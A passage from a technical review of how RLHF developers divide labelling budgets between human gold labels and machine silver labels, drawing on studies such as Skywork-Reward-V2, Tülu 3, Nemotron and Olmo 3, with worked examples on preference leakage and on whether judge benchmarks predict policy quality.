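The human gold labels made almost no difference when the judge trained on them once, alongside many more unfiltered machine labels. A developer who mixes the two kinds therefore has to decide how much weight to give each. Repeating the gold labels eight times was too much, and Xu and colleagues recommend repeating them more at first and less as gold labels accumulate.

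Buying the labels in several batches raised accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with buying them all at once, but smaller batches brought no clear further gain. Xu and colleagues suggest two batches, which a vendor could easily deliver. The pairs in their experiments stayed fixed, though, so this doesn't show that two batches are enough when the policy is changing.

RLTHF and uncertainty sampling also conflict on which pairs people should label. Xu and colleagues argue that it's inefficient to have people label pairs in the middle of the ranking, where the existing labels are right only slightly more than half the time. If the labels were 55% correct in the middle and 25% correct near the bottom, a hundred human labels would correct about 45 mistakes in the middle or 75 near the bottom.

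But the developer could reverse all the labels near the bottom at no cost, which would leave only 25 mistakes per hundred for people to correct. The middle would then be the better place to spend money. This depends on knowing how accurate the labels are in each region, which the developer could estimate from a small random sample of gold labels in each before committing the rest of the budget.

### Scores, comparisons and demonstrations

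A developer can also ask people for true values, such as their scores for items, instead of cheaper comparisons. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between the two. In its setting, two language models guess each item's value for free. An annotator charges 1 to say which guess is closer, or $\rho$ to give the true value.

The PCAL method uses an initial set of fully labelled items to estimate how informative each kind of label would be. It then selects the mix of labels that gives the most precise final estimate within the budget. A more detailed version also selects which items get which kind of label.

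They prove that comparisons can't replace true values completely. If true values contain information that comparisons lack, the error of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero. They also prove that, when the method doesn't choose between individual items, the best mix includes comparisons if

$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}$$

where $e_1$ measures the information from the true value, $e_2$ the information from a comparison together with the models' guesses, and $e_3$ the information from the guesses alone. If these are 10, 4 and 2, the ratio is 4. The developer should then buy some comparisons if a true value costs more than four times as much.

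Dong and colleagues tested PCAL on 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness, to estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on scores, and the intervals were still about as reliable as they should be. The team derived the comparisons from the human scores instead of asking people to make them. They also assumed that a score costs between 20 and 200 times as much as a comparison. Each score averaged five people's ratings, so if a comparison takes as long as one rating, the true ratio would be closer to 5, and comparisons would be less attractive.

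PCAL estimates a statistic rather than training a policy, but a similar trade-off arises between experts and cheaper crowd workers. Suppose a crowd worker agrees with the expert label 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes. By the $(2q-1)^2$ rule, each crowd label is worth 0.36 of an expert label, so crowd labels are better value if an expert label costs more than about 2.8 times as much. At 70% agreement, the break-even ratio rises to 6.25. The developer still needs some expert labels, because crowd workers may share a bias that only comparison with expert labels would reveal.

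Developers can also spend the money on demonstrations, which are responses that people write for the policy to imitate. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* and *RLTHF* both start preference training from policies already trained on demonstrations, and neither study counts these in its label budget. Their savings therefore apply to a developer who already has a policy that follows instructions, and don't show how many demonstrations to buy first.

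### More prompts or more responses to each prompt?

A developer can spread responses over many prompts or generate several for each of a few. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how far a policy's average score in a sample can differ from its true average. With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the part of the limit due to sampling is proportional to

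$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

Adding prompts reduces both terms, while adding responses per prompt reduces only the second. With 16,000 responses in total, this limit is 2.5 times as large for 1,000 prompts with 16 responses each as for 16,000 prompts with one each. So if every response costs the same, one response per prompt is best.

The answer changes when prompts are long, because the model has to read a prompt only once to write several responses to it. If reading the prompt costs $c_{\text{read}}$ and writing a response costs $c_{\text{write}}$, the best number of responses is

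$$K = \max\left\{1, \left(\frac{c_{\text{read}}}{c_{\text{write}}}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

If reading a long document costs eight times as much as writing a response, this rule gives four responses. A refined version gives more when scores vary more within prompts than between them.

This need not conflict with Asghari and colleagues' method, which generates 16 responses to every prompt, because the two deal with different costs. Tang and colleagues count the computing cost of sampled responses, each scored on its own, and their theory gives no rule for the number of gold labels. Asghari and colleagues generate many responses so they can choose an informative pair, then buy only one gold label for that prompt. This makes sense when gold labels are expensive and responses are cheap, and it still spreads the gold labels over as many prompts as possible.

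The same theory does have something to say about which responses the gold labels should cover. The judge's contribution to the error is at most

$$\mathcal{C}\,\sqrt{L}$$

where $L$ is the judge's mean squared error on the kind of responses it trained on, and $\mathcal{C}$ measures how far the policy's current responses have moved away from those. If $\mathcal{C}$ is 3, a judge with a typical error of 0.1 on its training responses could be wrong by up to 0.3 on average on the policy's, on a scale from 0 to 1. More gold labels on old responses can reduce only $L$. Gold labels on current responses can also bring $\mathcal{C}$ down, which supports keeping part of the gold budget for later in training.

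## Reports from large training pipelines

None of the budget studies required hiring annotators. Developers of large models often hire them, and some publish technical reports on how they combined human and machine labels. These reports can show that a method works at scale inside a complete system, but they rarely show how much the silver labels contributed. This is because developers tend to change the responses, the judge and the training settings together, and a full run costs too much to repeat with one part removed.

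### Gold and silver labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually large project of this kind. It also uses the terms gold and silver, but its silver labels differ from those in D2PO. LLM judges assign them after seeing similar pairs that people have labelled, and the labels train another judge, not a policy. The project produced eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

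The team gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources rather than generating new responses. Language models wrote the text in nearly all of these pairs. The team spent most of its effort deciding which of the existing labels to trust, and kept 26 million pairs for the final training set.

Stage 1 covers about 1 million pairs. Language models first describe each pair, including the type of task, how controversial the choice is and what a good response would need. Human annotators then label some of the pairs under a strict protocol. They may consult language models, and they have to use a search engine to check facts, but they make the final decision. These are the gold labels. The team then repeats three steps for eight rounds:

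1. They train a judge on the silver labels so far and keep the version that agrees best with the gold labels.
2. For each gold pair, they retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool. They take eight if the judge got the gold pair wrong. If the judge gave the right answer a probability of $p$, they take $8(1-p)$, rounded up.
3. A group of LLM judges labels the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The team combines repeated answers from each model, then combines the models.

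For each gold pair that the judge gets right with a probability of 0.9, the pipeline adds one new pair. It adds four when the probability is 0.6, so most of the new labels go to the kinds of pair the judge is more likely to get wrong. RLTHF also targets probable mistakes but sends them to people, whereas LLM judges do most of the labelling in this pipeline.

Liu and colleagues put the number of gold labels below 500,000, but it is probably much lower. They say fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. They estimate the cost at 10 to 70 cents per label, so 100,000 labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000.

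Stage 2 deals with the remaining tens of millions of pairs and needs no new human labels. Each pair keeps its original label if the best judge from Stage 1 gives the labelled winner a probability above 0.5. Otherwise the LLM judges choose the label, again with gold examples in the prompt. The team also trains a separate gold judge on human labels only. A further filter keeps a label if it matches the gold judge's choice and that of either the best judge or the LLM judges. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any further labelling.

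Using a judge to check existing labels differs from self-training, where a judge learns from its own guesses, because each pair already has a label from another source. Suppose that label is right 70% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two agree, the label is right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the original label is wrong only 63% of the time, so reversing it is much riskier than keeping a label the judge agrees with. If the judge and the original labeller share a bias, the labels they agree on will be less accurate than this.

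Liu's team tested the filter by having people check samples of its decisions. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. When two older judges filtered the labels together, people agreed with only 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversed ones.

### How much the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues ran most of their ablations on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. The table shows the judge's average score on several judge benchmarks during Stage 1. "Reversed labels" means the team also trained on the pairs whose labels were rejected during curation, with winner and loser swapped.

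| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by LLM judges and the best judge | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus reversed labels | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

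The team added another 12 million uncurated pairs in Stage 2, but the judge did no better than the one they had started with.

Human guidance raised the final score by 4.8 points when rejected labels were not reversed and by 8.5 points when they were. Reversing them added 4 points when people had guided the curation and almost nothing when they hadn't. This fits the theory section's argument that a developer can correct biased labels only by knowing which ones are wrong. The comparison may understate the value of human labels, because the filtering without human guidance seems to have used the main pipeline's best judge, which had learned from human-guided labels.

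In a separate ablation of a single round, filtering by LLM judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Showing those judges similar gold pairs added another 0.9 points. Filtering by people raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting judge.

These people had help, though. In another test, the team gave annotators different amounts of information:

| What the annotators had | Judge's score |
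|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the machine-written description of the pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Unaided annotators produced a gain of 0.4 points, which may not be real, because judges trained on the three sets of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. The full protocol produced a gain of 3.2 points. These results support using labels from people who work with search engines and language models, but give much weaker support for using quick human preferences. A developer with a fixed gold budget might do better to buy fewer labels and give annotators more time and tools for each one.

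Liu and colleagues also relabelled their gold pairs in different ways and measured agreement with the original gold labels. On pairs with an objective answer, LLM judges alone agreed 75% of the time, people working without language models 81%, and LLM judges with human guidance and retrieved examples 93%. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. By the $(2q-1)^2$ rule, a label at 93% accuracy is worth about three times as much as one at 75%. However, the test may favour the guided LLM judges because the people who made the gold labels had consulted some of the same models.

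In a training run on the 16 million curated pairs, a judge with 8 billion parameters overtook the best earlier open judge, which has 70 billion, after only 1.8% of the data, or about 290,000 pairs. The team had already filtered this dataset with judges from eight rounds of Stage 1. Those judges had needed labels of their own, so the result doesn't show that 290,000 labels would have been enough for the whole project.

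### A recipe for dividing the budget

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues turn these results into a budgeting recipe. The developer picks a target score for the judge, reads the required number of curated pairs off the team's training curve, and then divides the money between three kinds of work:

$$B = c_g n_g + c_s n_s + c_f n_f$$

The first two terms are the cost of gold and silver labels, as in the previous section. The third is the cost of filtering $n_f$ existing pairs at $c_f$ each. The suggested recipe is to buy gold labels first, on the order of 100,000, and then spend the rest of the money on silver labels and filtering until another million curated pairs adds less than some chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, to the judge's average score.

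Their worked example has a budget of $50,000 and prices of 50 cents for a gold label, 5 cents for a silver label and 1 cent for filtering a pair. Buying 100,000 gold labels would use the whole budget, so they suggest 50,000 gold labels, 500,000 silver labels and several million filtered pairs. This plan exceeds the budget, because the gold and silver labels cost $25,000 each and leave nothing for filtering. Filtering 3 million pairs would bring the total to $80,000. A division that fits is 50,000 gold labels for $25,000, 200,000 silver labels for $10,000 and 1.5 million filtered pairs for $15,000.

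A gold label in this example costs ten times as much as a silver one, while Lambert puts the ratio at a hundred or more. At $5 each, the price in the previous section's example, 50,000 gold labels would cost $250,000. The recipe also requires millions of existing pairs to filter, and its target is a score on judge benchmarks, which may not predict how good the resulting policy will be.

### Pipelines that train the policy on machine labels

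Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented case in which machine labels train the policy directly. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline, which collects responses to 271,000 prompts from several strong models. GPT-4o scores the responses. The highest-scoring one becomes the winner, a lower-scoring one becomes the loser, and the policy trains on the pairs with DPO. The scoring cost about $10,000, or just under 4 cents per prompt.

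GPT-4o is a general model that was not trained on gold labels for this task. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are closer to D2PO because their judges learn from human preferences first. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained a judge on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of which came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two human-labeled datasets.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative judge, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning to match known rankings and helpfulness scores. The training data were HelpSteer3, machine-written safety examples and part of a public set of 140,000 votes from a chatbot comparison site. NVIDIA chose this type of judge because other studies had found it generalises better than a Bradley-Terry judge and lowers the risk of reward hacking. Raychev and colleagues' results, described in the scaling section, make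 that less certain, since most of their policies reached a higher peak rating with judges that answered directly.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge based on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compares every pair of the policy's responses to each prompt. This makes good use of each batch of responses, but the computation grows quickly with the number of responses. Sixteen responses to one prompt would need 120 comparisons, each with its own written reasoning. The pipeline also adjusts the rewards for length and gives a bonus to good responses that are short. Chen and colleagues used a length penalty for much the same purpose when their policies labelled their own responses.

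An LLM judge plays a smaller role in training the Allen Institute's later models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of the model was trained with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the responses to prompts involving maths, code and precise instructions. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, and for these Qwen3 32B scored each response from 0 to 1, sometimes after comparing it with a reference answer.

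The team removed the KL penalty and reports that this did not lead to over-optimisation. That is useful evidence about this mixture of rewards, but it is weak evidence about training on a judge alone, because most of the rewards came from programs that don't share a judge's biases.

### Preferring the stronger model's answer

The Olmo 3 team used no judge in the preference stage before reinforcement learning. It had Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B each answer 200,000 prompts, and always marked the larger model's answer as the winner. The team chose this rule partly because few open reasoning models were available to supply varied responses for a judge to compare.

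Geng and colleagues had tested the rule on Tülu 3. They kept the starting policy and the prompts but replaced the strong models' responses and the GPT-4o labels. For each prompt, they used a response from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 as the preferred one and a response from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as the rejected one. The resulting policy matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, even though the starting policy, which had 8 billion parameters, was already about as good as the 3-billion-parameter model or better.

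This works because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. In one of their experiments, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters normally wrote about 5.9 bold section headings per response. When it learned to imitate responses with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When it learned by DPO to prefer three headings over two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The model had learned that more headings are better, but not when to stop. A rule that always favours the larger model's response could exaggerate the larger model's habits in the same way, whether or not they improve the answers.

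The comparison with Tülu 3 changed the responses as well as the labels, so it doesn't show that the rule labels pairs as accurately as GPT-4o. Another experiment isolates the effect of the labels better. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a related 3-billion-parameter model answered the same 50,000 prompts, and the larger model then trained on the pairs. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when its own answers were labelled as winners, as the rule prescribes, and fell to 63.2 when the smaller model's were. The rule's labels clearly help, but the gain is small.

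*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) later found similarly small effects using several pairs of models as the source of winners and losers. Averaged over these pairs, the change in benchmark scores ranged from −0.14% to +0.82%, depending on the policy and dataset. The lowest figure was for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on prompts from its own original preference dataset. The rule may therefore depend heavily on choosing the right pair of models.

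Preferring the stronger model's response by rule can't replace a judge for on-policy pairs, where neither response comes from a stronger model. In the experiments in earlier sections, the largest gains came from labelling fresh responses, which still requires a judge or a gold source. Even for fixed pairs, the two kinds of label may work well together. *Olmo 3* describes adding LLM-judged pairs to the rule-based ones for the version of the model that answers without long reasoning, and reports that each kind brought gains the other did not.

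NVIDIA did almost the opposite when it trained the *Nemotron-Cascade* judge. The training data includes pairs in which the weaker model wrote the good response and the stronger model wrote the bad one, for example because the team gave the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. If the stronger model had written every good response, the judge could have learned to recognise that model's style instead of assessing the answer.

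### When the evaluator is related to the labeller

Large pipelines often use one language model to label the training data and another to evaluate the policy. If the two models are related, the policy may score well because it has learned preferences that the two models share. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this inflates scores.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of a smaller model, called students, each to imitate one set of answers. For each pair of students, they compared the verdicts of the two models that had taught them. With $w_{ii}$ for student $i$'s win rate when its own teacher is the evaluator, and $\bar w_i$ for the average of its win rates under the two teachers, the leakage score is

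$$\frac12\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right)$$

The score is 20% if each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, and zero if the teachers agree.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6%. With GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, possibly because those two models have similar preferences. Using a model related to the teacher as the evaluator reduced the problem but did not always remove it. The score was 8.9% with a closely related model from the same family and 2.8% with more distantly related models.

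Those students copied their teachers' text, which a policy trained on silver labels doesn't do. Li and colleagues also tested a setup closer to silver-label training. They first trained the student on human-written data, then had it write two responses to each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini picked the better one, and the student trained on these choices with DPO. The leakage score fell to an average of 5.2%, about equivalent to winning 52.6% of comparisons under one evaluator and 47.4% under the other. The score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the second figure is small enough to be chance.

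Li and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons makes a model less likely to memorise its data. A simpler explanation is that the student learns from each label only which of its own two responses the teacher prefers, while a full answer shows it the teacher's wording, layout and tone. But this result comes from a single round of training, and a policy trained on one judge's preferences for thousands of steps could absorb more of them.

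Much of the leakage seems to come from style. In the imitation experiments, when another model rewrote the students' responses to remove their style but keep their meaning, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, but the teachers could not reliably recognise their own students' responses. So asking the evaluator whether it recognises a response would not reveal the problem.

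This affects some results in earlier sections, including one of the D2PO chat tests, where GPT-4 supplied the gold labels and GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, judged the benchmark. The comparison with the gold-only method is probably fairly safe, because both policies learned from GPT-4 and any leakage should help both, but the comparison with the starting policy is less so. The simplest precaution is to have people or an unrelated model evaluate the policy.

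### Judge benchmarks and the policies they predict

Developers usually choose a judge by its score on a benchmark such as RewardBench, because training a policy with each candidate would cost far more. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open judges and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably raise scores on seven other judge benchmarks.

They also trained policies with four of their own judges, two older and two new. The judge columns show accuracy in percent, and the policy columns show the average score on four chat benchmarks:

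| Judge | RewardBench | Average of seven judge benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen 2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New, Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

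The older Llama judge and the new Qwen3 judge have almost the same score on RewardBench, but the policies trained with the Qwen3 judge scored 6.6 and 4.3 points higher. Ranking the four judges by their average score on seven benchmarks gave the same order as ranking them by the scores of the policies they were used to train. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only four judges from one team.

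The older Llama judge also made the Llama policy slightly worse than supervised training alone, but improved the Qwen policy by 5.9 points. No single benchmark score for the judge can predict both results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers one possible reason. A judge can separate one policy's responses clearly but give another's nearly equal scores. The second policy then learns slowly, even if the judge ranks its responses correctly.

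The evidence is mixed on whether scores on RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, predict policy quality. The benchmark ranked these four judges in the same order as their policies, although the older Gemma judge and the new Qwen3 judge were only 0.2 points apart. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that judges with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to produce worse policies. Some of the policy gains in the table could be due to leakage, because language models grade these chat benchmarks and GPT-4o was one of the models that labelled the new judges' training data.

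A judge can average higher than another across many benchmarks and still agree with people less often. The new judge with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o. But on a held-out set of human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people 74.3% of the time and the new judge 71.0%.
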